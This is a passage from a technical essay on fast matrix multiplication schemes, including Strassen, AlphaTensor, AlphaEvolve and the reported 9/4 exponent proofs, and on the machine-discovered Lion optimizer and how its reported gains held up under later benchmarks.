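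p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

Additions and subtractions then produce the four entries:

c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆

c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂

c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆

c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃

Expanding the formulas confirms them. For c₁₂, p₁ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ and p₂ expands to a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel in the sum, which leaves the correct entry, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

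Strassen's scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions, compared with 4 for the textbook method. For single numbers, saving one multiplication isn't worth 14 more additions. But the formulas don't rely on swapping the factors in a product, so they still hold when each entry is itself a matrix. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each split into four 2,048 × 2,048 blocks, the scheme uses seven block products instead of eight. A block product takes about 2 × 2,048³ operations and a block addition takes 2,048², so the 14 extra additions take about 0.3% as many operations as the saved product.

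The same scheme can compute each of the seven block products, and so on down to single numbers. Each time the size n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the total is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. In general, a scheme that multiplies m × m matrices with r multiplications gives the exponent log r / log m. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest value that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

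This is why researchers spend so much effort on tiny matrices. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams explains that the best algorithm for a 100 × 100 matrix is hard to find by looking at it, but that people can turn a fast algorithm for small matrices into one for large matrices. For 4 × 4 matrices, using Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications and gives Strassen's exponent of 2.807. A scheme with 48 multiplications gives 2.792, and one with 47 gives 2.777. Going from 49 to 48 saves only 2% of the multiplications at each level of recursion, but the saving compounds to 12% for n = 4,096 if the recursion continues down to single numbers.

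### How AlphaTensor searched

In October 2022, Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. They adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and turned the search for a multiplication scheme into a single-player game.

The board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices it measures 4 × 4 × 4, with one axis each for the entries of A, B and C. It has a 1 wherever an entry of A times an entry of B contributes to an entry of C, and a 0 everywhere else. The array therefore has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the textbook method. For 4 × 4 matrices it measures 16 × 16 × 16 and has 64 1s.

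Each multiplication in a scheme corresponds to three vectors. The vector u contains the coefficients for the entries of A, v those for the entries of B, and w those with which the result enters C. For Strassen's p₁, u selects a₁₁, v selects b₁₂ minus b₂₂, and w adds the result to c₁₂ and c₂₂. The three vectors define an array u ⊗ v ⊗ w, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. A scheme with R multiplications is correct exactly when its arrays add up to the matrix multiplication tensor T:

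T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

Finding a better scheme therefore means writing T as a shorter sum. Standard linear algebra finds the shortest such sum for a two-dimensional array, but nobody knows an efficient general method for three-dimensional arrays.

AlphaTensor starts with T on the board. On each move it picks three vectors, u, v and w, and subtracts the array u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the board. When only zeros remain, the moves form a correct scheme. The program loses one point per move, so the shortest scheme scores highest. If it runs out of moves first, it loses more points, based on an estimate of how many moves the remainder would need. With coefficients from −2 to 2, the 4 × 4 game has 5^48, or more than 10^33, possible moves at every turn. A neural network therefore suggests moves and predicts the final score, and a tree search looks ahead from the best suggestions. DeepMind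 trained the network on games the network had played and on artificial boards made by adding up random arrays of the same form, so that each board came with a solution.

AlphaTensor's best-known result was a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in over fifty years. But it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same in this arithmetic, so some terms cancel that otherwise would not. Neural network weights are ordinary numbers, so the scheme can't be used for training. For ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found thousands of new 4 × 4 schemes with 49 multiplications but none with fewer.

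In a second experiment, more relevant to training, DeepMind kept the one-point penalty for each move and added a reward at the end of the game based on how fast the finished scheme ran on an Nvidia V100 or a second-generation Google TPU. AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply matrices with 8,192 rows, divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. DeepMind reported that the resulting algorithms multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual routines on the same hardware. Both chips were several years old by 2022, and the gain depends heavily on the chip.

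### The records after AlphaTensor

AlphaTensor also reduced the number of multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. A week after the announcement, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, two researchers in Linz, reduced it to 95, according to Lifeboat's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI*. They started from AlphaTensor's scheme, according to a discussion of their short reply, *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022).

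Kauers and Moosbauer's method, which they soon published as the flip graph, needs no neural network. It starts from any correct scheme and looks for two multiplications that share a vector, say a. It then applies the identity

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

The new scheme is different but still correct, and it has the same number of multiplications. The program makes such flips at random, often many millions of them. Now and then two multiplications come to share two vectors, and they merge into one:

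a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′)

A random walk of this kind takes little computation and competes well with AlphaTensor's far more elaborate search. Later work that looked only at schemes with a threefold symmetry reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices. In September 2026, a search on GPUs reached 245 for 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2. Neither result beats Strassen's exponent of 2.807, which would require at most 91 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices and at most 235 for 7 × 7. They help only with matrices whose size doesn't divide evenly into halves.

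The next improvement on 49 came in May 2025 from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps the best. It found a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications and complex coefficients. Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier paper had announced a similar result. Complex coefficients are fine for complex matrices but inefficient for real ones, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. The 48 products could therefore require as many as 144 real multiplications.

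Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers in June 2025, using a symmetry of matrix multiplication. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(UAV)(V⁻¹BW) = U(AB)W

One can therefore transform A and B, apply a scheme to the results, and undo U and W at the end. Absorbing these transformations into the coefficients gives a new scheme with the same number of multiplications, so every scheme belongs to an infinite family. Dumas and colleagues found a scheme in the same family as AlphaEvolve's that has only rational coefficients and works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. In the same way, they made a rational version of AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications, down from the previous best of 66.

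| Scheme | Multiplications | Arithmetic | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2, Strassen (1969) | 7 | Any | 2.807 |
| 4 × 4, AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Modulo 2 | 2.777 |
| 4 × 4, AlphaEvolve, made rational by Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Any with division by 2 | 2.792 |
| 5 × 5, flip graph with symmetry (2025) | 93 | Any | 2.816 |
| 7 × 7, GPU search (2026) | 245 | Modulo 2 | 2.827 |

### The exponent is exactly 9/4

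None of these schemes came near the best known exponent. Mathematicians had long since moved from small schemes to large, indirect constructions, which had brought ω below 2.3714. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists the last two records set with such constructions as 2.371339 and 2.371177. The second probably came from a 2026 paper, cited in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026), that used AlphaEvolve to improve the exponent. If so, AlphaEvolve helped lower the exponent by 0.000162.

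In late September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that ω is below 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers. A second paper, dated October 2, lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass then gave an explicit algorithm, which makes the idea easier to follow.

Pass works with polynomials, which are cheap to multiply. Two polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications, not ab. Suppose the aim is to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, …, P_{c+1}. That would normally take c + 1 polynomial products. Instead, form c combinations

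Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁

and multiply each by A. Shifting the results and adding them makes everything in the middle cancel:

AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE_c = AP₁ − z^c AP_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two products on the right don't overlap. The low coefficients then give AP₁, subtracting AE₁ gives AP₂, and so on. So c multiplications give c + 1 products, but this doesn't yet save anything, because each Eⱼ has one more coefficient than Pⱼ.

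The saving comes from the gap between the end of AP₁ and the start of z^c AP_{c+1}. OpenAI's proof contains a way to hide part of one more product there, with a formal parameter ε to keep it apart from the others. Pass generalizes this, so that c multiplications give c + 2 products. If the polynomials start with c/3 coefficients each, they grow by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Repeating the trick in many variables compounds both the gain and the growth. Further steps convert the polynomial products into matrix products, and the result is a scheme like Strassen's, only vastly larger. For a given c, it can reach any exponent above

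(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The expression equals 2.367 at c = 10, already below the old record, and 2.261 at c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms tends to 3/2 and the whole expression tends to 9/4.

Other mathematicians soon proved the bound for every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide as usual (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, 2026; Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, 2026). Amanov and colleagues also treated matrices that aren't square, showing for example that multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes little more than n⁴ operations, the number of entries in the result. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could bring the exponent below 9/4, though a different method still might.

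OpenAI excluded that possibility on November 24 with an AI-generated proof that ω equals 9/4 exactly. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the theorem also sets a minimum for every matrix size. Any method for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The proof assumes that an algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would fall below a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction.

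OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in the proof-checking language Lean. According to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an independent rebuild of all 592 modules of the Lean code passed two checking programs.

The proof is a major achievement in mathematics, but it doesn't speed up any practical computation. Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic", meaning that it is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large ever to occur, and describes its hidden constants as enormous. They are enormous because a single packing with 2d variables uses c^(2d) polynomial products, and the exponent approaches 9/4 only when both c and d are large. Even c = 10 and d = 10 require 10^20 products in one packing. Maier also expects no effect on practical computing.

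At practical sizes, the lower bound is far below the number of multiplications Strassen's scheme uses. For n = 8,192, the bound is about 3.2 × 10^8, whereas Strassen's scheme, with recursion down to single numbers, uses 9.7 × 10^10. The bound therefore does not rule out a scheme that uses about 1/300 as many multiplications as Strassen's at that size, but nobody has found one that comes close.

### Why training still relies on the standard method

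Strassen's scheme is over fifty years old and has small constants, yet training software rarely uses it, partly because of the additions it requires. With recursion down to single numbers, it takes 7n^2.807 − 6n² operations, compared with 2n³ − n² for the textbook method. That is 5% more operations at n = 512 and 8% fewer at n = 1,024. On real machines, the matrices must be much larger before the scheme breaks even. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) puts the break-even point for full recursion at sizes too large to be practical on any machine. Programmers who use the scheme therefore apply it only for the first one or two levels of recursion and compute the smaller products with the standard routine, much as AlphaTensor's hardware experiment did.

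Memory traffic makes the additions slower than their number suggests. A chip uses each number it loads many times when it multiplies two large blocks, but only once when it adds them. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 half-precision operations per second in its matrix units, but can move only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to and from its main memory. Adding two m × m blocks requires reading both and writing the result, which moves 6m² bytes in half precision. At these rates, Strassen's 18 additions take as long as the one block multiplication they save when m is about 16,000, so a single use of the scheme saves time only for matrices with more than about 32,000 rows. The weight matrices of large language models usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows, and labs often split them over several chips.

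This estimate is rough and somewhat understates the advantage of Strassen's method. A carefully written kernel can do some of the additions while it loads the blocks for multiplication, which avoids much of the memory traffic, and no chip reaches its peak speed on standard products either. But the estimate still shows how the hardware has changed. The same calculation for a V100 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives a break-even point just below 4,000 rows, which is consistent with AlphaTensor finding a speedup at 8,192. Since then, chipmakers have increased the speed of the matrix units much more than that of memory. The matrix units also add up the products of the standard method without taking extra time, while the additions in a fast scheme run on slower, general-purpose parts of the chip.

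AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications is less practical than Strassen's. The ordinary version with the fewest additions and scalings needs 230 of them, while using Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme twice needs 49 multiplications but only 165 additions. AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore saves one block product but needs 65 more additions and scalings. By the same estimate for the H100, this saves time only for matrices with more than roughly 230,000 rows.

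Data traffic between chips causes a similar problem when many of them work together. *Parallelizing Complex Matrix Multiplication* (2026) studies products of complex matrices, which can be split into three real products and computed by separate groups of processors. In layouts that keep extra copies of the data, splitting the work this way stops helping much sooner with Strassen's scheme than with the standard method.

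Rounding error is the other obstacle. In Strassen's formula for c₁₂, the term a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel in exact arithmetic. But a chip's matrix unit takes inputs with few digits, so the software has to round sums such as b₁₂ − b₂₂ before multiplying. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. If a₁₁b₂₂ is 1,000 and the correct value of c₁₂ is 1, an error of 4 may remain after the cancellation. The standard method avoids this error because it doesn't use a₁₁b₂₂ to compute c₁₂.

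*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), by the same three researchers, calculates how fast such errors can grow. Its bounds apply to the largest error in any entry, relative to the largest entries of the two inputs. When n quadruples, the bound grows by a factor of 144 for Strassen's scheme and 288 for their first rational scheme with 48 multiplications. The textbook bound for the standard method grows by only 16. The researchers searched the same family of schemes again and found a version with a factor of 148, close to Strassen's. On random matrices, it was more accurate than earlier fast schemes. However, it needs 284 additions and scalings, compared with 230 for the leanest version, which increases memory traffic.

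These are worst-case bounds, and one or two levels of a fast scheme may well do no harm in 32-bit arithmetic. But labs have moved training to 16-bit and even 8-bit numbers because chips handle them much faster. Switching from 32 to 16 bits typically at least doubles the speed of a matrix product, whereas one level of Strassen's scheme saves at most an eighth of the multiplications. A scheme that needs 32-bit precision therefore loses more speed than it gains.

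### A saving that grows with scale but leaves the model unchanged

A practical algorithm with an exponent near 9/4 would be extremely valuable, and its effect would resemble that of a better learning method. For square matrices, it would reduce n³ operations to about n^2.25, a saving by a factor that grows as n^0.75. Suppose a lab increases the width and depth of its models together, trains on data in proportion to the number of weights, and does nearly all its computation in square products. If a training run takes C operations with standard multiplication, the width grows as C^(1/6) and the saving as C^(1/8), so the same run would take only about C^(7/8) operations with the new algorithm. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05), it falls as the −0.057th power of the operations performed. If only the width grows, the exponent is about −0.062. The loss curve would become steeper by about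 as much as in the earlier example, where the old method needed 16 times as much compute after a millionfold increase.

Training with a multiplication scheme that uses fewer operations would produce the same weights, up to rounding, as training with the standard method, and the network would need just as many tokens to reach a given loss. Multiplication schemes are therefore execution speedups, however large the saving and however much it grows with scale, though someone who looked only at the loss and the number of operations might record a capability gain. For now, this distinction takes very little credit away from AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, because the schemes that lower the exponent don't speed up training in practice either.

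## The Lion optimizer and how its gains held up

An optimizer, unlike a multiplication scheme, changes the trained model. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Lion, an optimizer named from "EvoLved Sign Momentum". A machine search at Google found it, and it fits into three short lines. Unlike VeLO, Lion is a formula, so anyone can read it, add it to existing training software and test it against AdamW.

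### How the search worked

The search treated an optimizer as a short program that takes the weights, the gradient and the learning rate and returns the change to the weights. The program also has two variables, each as large as the weights, to store information between steps. AdamW uses them for its two running averages. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions, such as a square root or a weighted average, to earlier variables or constants.

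A mutation inserts a line, deletes one, or changes one of the inputs to a line. The inputs include constants, so the search could adjust settings such as the weight decay. Many lines have no effect on the result. The search kept them because a later mutation can connect such a line to the rest of the program, making a bigger change than a single mutation otherwise could.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Chen and colleagues drew over two million at random, and the best of them did much worse than AdamW on a small test task. The real search therefore started from AdamW. It kept a population of 1,000 programs and repeated one cycle:

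1. Pick two programs at random.
2. Copy the one with the better score and mutate the copy.
3. Train a small model with the copy and score the result on held-out data.
4. Add the copy to the population and drop the oldest program.

The small training runs took at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip. Before each run, a quick check filtered out programs with errors and identified those that computed the same thing as an earlier one. Late in the search, about 89% of new programs were such duplicates, and reusing the earlier scores cut the compute needed about tenfold. One search used 100 chips for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run. Including repeats and restarts, the total was about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of VeLO's meta-training, though the chips may have differed.

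A search like this could succeed just by finding better settings for AdamW. To check, Chen and colleagues ran an evolutionary search with four times the compute that could change only AdamW's constants. The full search still did clearly better.

The harder problem was that the target tasks were over 10,000 times larger than the search tasks. Chen and colleagues tested programs from two searches on a task about 500 times larger than the one used for scoring. In the first search, the programs began to get worse on the larger task after 15% of the search, while their scores on the small task kept rising. In the second, this happened at 90%, and its best program was better than the first search's. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on increasingly large tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger went on to one a hundred times larger, and so on.

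The funnel removes programs that work only on small models. It would also discard early any optimizer whose loss falls faster as models grow, if that optimizer outperforms others only at large sizes.

### From the raw program to three lines

Even without its useless lines, the winning program was odd. It clipped the gradient and took the arcsine. It computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. It also divided a variable by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of finding its sign. Chen and colleagues deleted the cosine, found that the clipping and the arcsine made no difference to quality, and rewrote the rest by hand. For a weight w with gradient g and running average m, Lion's rule is

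c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here η is the step size, including any schedule, λ is the weight decay, and sign(c) is 1 or −1. The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

The second default is partly a result of rounding. The discovered program updates the stored variable with two averaging steps, which use the constants 0.899 and 1.109. Together, the steps amount to one running average whose factor is the product of the constants, 0.997, giving it a memory of roughly 330 steps. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which lowered the product to 0.99 and shortened the memory to about 100 steps.

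If m = 0.2 and g = −1, then c = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.08. Because c is positive, Lion lowers the weight by η (ignoring weight decay), although the latest gradient alone would raise it. The running average becomes 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.188. If the gradient stays at −1, Lion lowers the weight for eight steps in total and raises it on the ninth.

From the same starting point, AdamW also gets 0.08, because its running average has a factor of 0.9. It then divides by the typical size of the gradient. If the average squared gradient was 0.04 before this step, the weight moves by about 0.4 of a full step, compared with a full step for Lion. AdamW also stores the 0.08, so another gradient of −1 is enough to reverse its direction. Lion gives the current gradient a weight of 0.1 when computing the update direction but only 0.01 in the average it stores.

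Those two separate factors are the most original part of Lion, since people had already designed optimizers that follow the sign of a running average. When Chen and colleagues used a single factor for both purposes, a vision transformer (a Transformer for images) reached 79.5% accuracy with a factor of 0.9 and 79.9% with 0.99 on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. AdamW reached 80.1% and Lion 80.8%.

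Lion stores one running average per weight, whereas AdamW stores two. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, 16-bit averages take up 15 gigabytes with Lion and 30 with AdamW, on top of the memory for weights and gradients. One vision transformer needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW and 8 with Lion. Training steps also ran 2–15% faster with Lion.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues tested Lion on images, text and combinations of the two, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer.

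| Task | AdamW or Adafactor | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer with 87 million weights | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| The same with strong data augmentation | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 (an older, convolutional design) | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy without ImageNet training, large image-and-text model | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Error score for generated 256 × 256 images (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |

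Lion saved the most compute when pretraining on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images. A vision transformer with 305 million weights, trained with Lion, matched one with 633 million trained with AdamW. It needed a third of the pretraining compute to match the larger model on two versions of the ImageNet test, and a fifth on another. The claim that Lion cuts pretraining compute by up to five times comes from this result. In image generation, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

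The results on text depended on the dataset. On a collection of books, a language model with 731 million weights reached the same loss with Lion in half the steps it needed with AdamW. But on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights had the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on benchmarks, though their lead in text generation fell from 1.0 point for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure, and suggested that optimizers differ less when data is plentiful and good.

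Some of Lion's two-point gain on ImageNet probably also comes from a batch size that was far from AdamW's best. The main comparison used batches of 4,096 images. In a separate test with strong augmentation, Lion did best at that size and AdamW at 256. Lion's tolerance for large batches is still a real advantage, because a lab can spread them over many chips.

### What equal tuning left of the gains

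Lion was one of many optimizers whose inventors reported large gains over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) suspected that weak baselines explained many of these gains. Several papers had used AdamW to train a model with about 100 million weights at a learning rate taken from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup reported for most new optimizers.

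Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. The amount of training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per weight. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those its inventors used, varied one setting at a time over a grid, and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved. On the larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. The best settings differed considerably between optimizers. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so using the same value for both in a comparison is unfair to one of them.

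The speedup ratio comes from fitting a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of data for each model size, then using it to estimate how much data AdamW needs to reach a given loss. The method uses only final losses because loss curves can cross while the learning rate decays.

Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Wen and colleagues did not include Lion in their runs with 1.2 billion weights, so the size of its disadvantage at that scale is unknown.

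The optimizers that clearly beat AdamW were matrix-based, like Muon. Their speedup ratios never exceeded about 1.4, and Muon's fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights, where NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW, did about as well. Even a good implementation of a matrix-based optimizer can add up to 10% to the time per step, which would cancel most of the benefit of a 1.1-fold reduction in data. Muon's lower loss also no longer led to better benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW.

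Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights trained on the Chinchilla amount of data, but that forecast is uncertain. The parallel loss curves for AdamW and Muon described earlier suggest that Muon has a lasting advantage, and the developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 chose it for far larger models. One possible reason is that such models train on much more data per weight. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of data, though at the highest ratios of data to weights another of these optimizers, Soap, overtook Muon.

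A study from the Swiss university EPFL ranked the optimizers differently. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights. AdEMAMix and MARS, both extensions of AdamW, performed best at the largest size. AdEMAMix adds a slower running average of the gradient, and MARS reduces noise in the gradient. Both beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of MARS.

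Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The Swiss group did its most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favors methods that average out the noise. Batch size can't explain the difference at 720 million weights, where the Swiss group used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute that difference to tuning. They searched more learning rates, found that higher ones worked best, and tuned Muon's rate for the embeddings separately. This is one side's account, but it fits the general finding that a poorly chosen learning rate can reverse a ranking.

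The two studies agree on Lion. In Semenov and colleagues' runs with 124 million weights, Lion did poorly with the smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones. It also beat AdamW after a longer warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. A high weight decay of 0.5 helped it in short runs. At 720 million weights, however, Lion did worse than AdamW, even with large batches and a retuned learning rate.

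Neither study trained image models, so neither refutes the original vision results. Their language results match an earlier one from Chen and colleagues, who saw no gain in perplexity on their largest dataset.

Developers of leading language models seem to have reached the same conclusion. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimizers used for the 28 highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and for other well-known models. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Some developers have not disclosed their optimizer, so one of them may be using Lion. Outside language models, Google used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

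### Later searches for better rules

Machine searches for optimizers have become much cheaper since 2023. Marfinetz (2025), in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, ran one in about 13 hours on a single older GPU. Each candidate was a weighted sum of up to four terms from a list of seven, together with its settings and a learning-rate schedule. After 50 generations of 50 candidates, the winner was

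w ← w − η(0.73 sign(g) + 3.63 m/(√v + ε))

with a small weight decay. On three image tasks it scored 2.6% higher than Adam overall and 7.7% higher on the hardest. Marfinetz sees the sign term as independent support for Lion's approach. The support is weak, because the sign was one of only seven terms on offer and the Adam term has five times its weight.

Much of the gain may come from the settings. The winner's step size was 0.0012, but its Adam term was multiplied by 3.63, giving that term an effective step size of about 0.0044, over four times Adam's usual 0.001. The winner also evolved a warmup and a decaying schedule, and Marfinetz reports no comparable tuning for Adam. The final test runs lasted 1,000 steps, and Lion was not among the baselines.

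Language models have since taken over proposing candidates. In *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a research agent (a language model that edits code and runs experiments without step-by-step direction) was told to improve the Muon optimizer. The researchers pointed out that Muon stores one fewer number per weight than AdamW and asked whether the spare memory could help. The agent worked for over 20 hours without intervention and ran more than 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time. Its best version lowered perplexity by about 5% compared with Muon on a model with 124 million weights.

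About two of those five points came from adding weight decay. The agent had started from Semenov and colleagues' code, in which the basic version of Muon applies no weight decay to the weight matrices. Semenov and colleagues had already shown that adding it makes Muon much better, so this part of the gain comes from fixing a weak baseline. The other three points came from normalizing the running average before the Newton–Schulz step. A 3% drop in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.03. At a loss of around 3.4, which is typical for this model size, the curves from the first section show that this is equivalent to about 20% of compute. This would be a substantial gain over Muon if it held for other model sizes and datasets, but the agent tested only one of each. The agent also found three papers by human researchers that add normalization to Muon in other ways, and Zimmer and colleagues do not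 claim that the combination is new.

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) searches over short programs, as the work that produced Lion did, but restricts what they can contain. A special-purpose language provides building blocks such as running averages, signs, row normalization and Muon's orthogonalized direction, and a compiler rejects combinations that make no sense. A language model plays four roles. The theorist proposes a hypothesis, the designer writes several programs based on it, the engineer compiles and tests them, and the reviewer scores the results. If the search keeps failing, the reviewer can add a small new building block to the language. Candidates are tested on progressively larger models, and the final choice depends on a long training run because the programs that do best in short tests are often fragile.

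The winner, RS-MR, is a variation on Muon. It normalizes the rows of the orthogonalized update, damps the whole update and weakens it in selected blocks of the matrix. Li and colleagues report that it consistently beat Muon in their own pretraining tests while using nearly the same amount of memory. As with Celo2, AdamW still updates the vectors and embeddings.

Each of these searches produced a result close to the human designs it was given. Chen and colleagues saw the same bias in their search, and acknowledged that their list of functions lacked what a program would need to build an advanced matrix-based optimizer such as Shampoo. Lion's search therefore had little chance of finding the kind of method that later beat AdamW. OPTScientist could find one because people had invented Muon by 2026, and the researchers had included Muon's main operation in OPTScientist's list.

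### The case that Lion changed learning

Lion's update rule clearly differs from AdamW's, and in vision the difference seems to go beyond speed. The vision transformer that gained two points of accuracy on ImageNet made more errors on its training images than the one trained with AdamW, so its advantage was in generalizing to new images. On JFT, a model trained with Lion for a million steps also beat one of the same design that other researchers had trained with AdamW for four million. If AdamW had stopped improving by then, this would be evidence that Lion improved what the model could learn, not only how fast it learned.

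Theory seems to support the idea that Lion looks for something different. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023) shows that Lion minimizes the loss under a condition, which is that no weight may be larger than 1/λ in either direction. The reason is visible once the terms of the update are rearranged:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλ(−sign(c)/λ)

At every step, Lion moves each weight a small fraction ηλ of the way towards either 1/λ or −1/λ. A weight inside these limits therefore stays inside them, and a weight outside is drawn back in. The Frank–Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, follows the same pattern, and *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) cites a proof that Lion is a special case of the stochastic version of Frank–Wolfe.

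AdamW appears to solve the same problem, which weakens this as an argument for Lion. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the conditions for a minimum under the same limit of 1/λ on the weights. It also shows that in the long run AdamW behaves like an optimizer that follows the sign of the gradient. The proof assumes that every step uses the full dataset. Small batches add noise, and Dereich and colleagues prove that Adam can then miss the minimum of even a very simple problem. So Lion and AdamW may still behave differently in practice.

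The limit also often has no effect. Chen and colleagues trained their language model with 7.5 billion weights for about 100,000 steps, with a step size of at most 0.0001 and λ = 0.01. The sign term could therefore move each weight by at most about 10 in total, well short of the limit of 100. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves more generally that Lion never reaches the limit if weight decay is weak enough, and that it then converges at the same rate as plain stochastic gradient descent. In one of the vision experiments, λ was 10 and the limit was only 0.1, so the limit could have mattered there. But AdamW's own weight decay, which Chen and colleagues had tuned, could impose the same limit.

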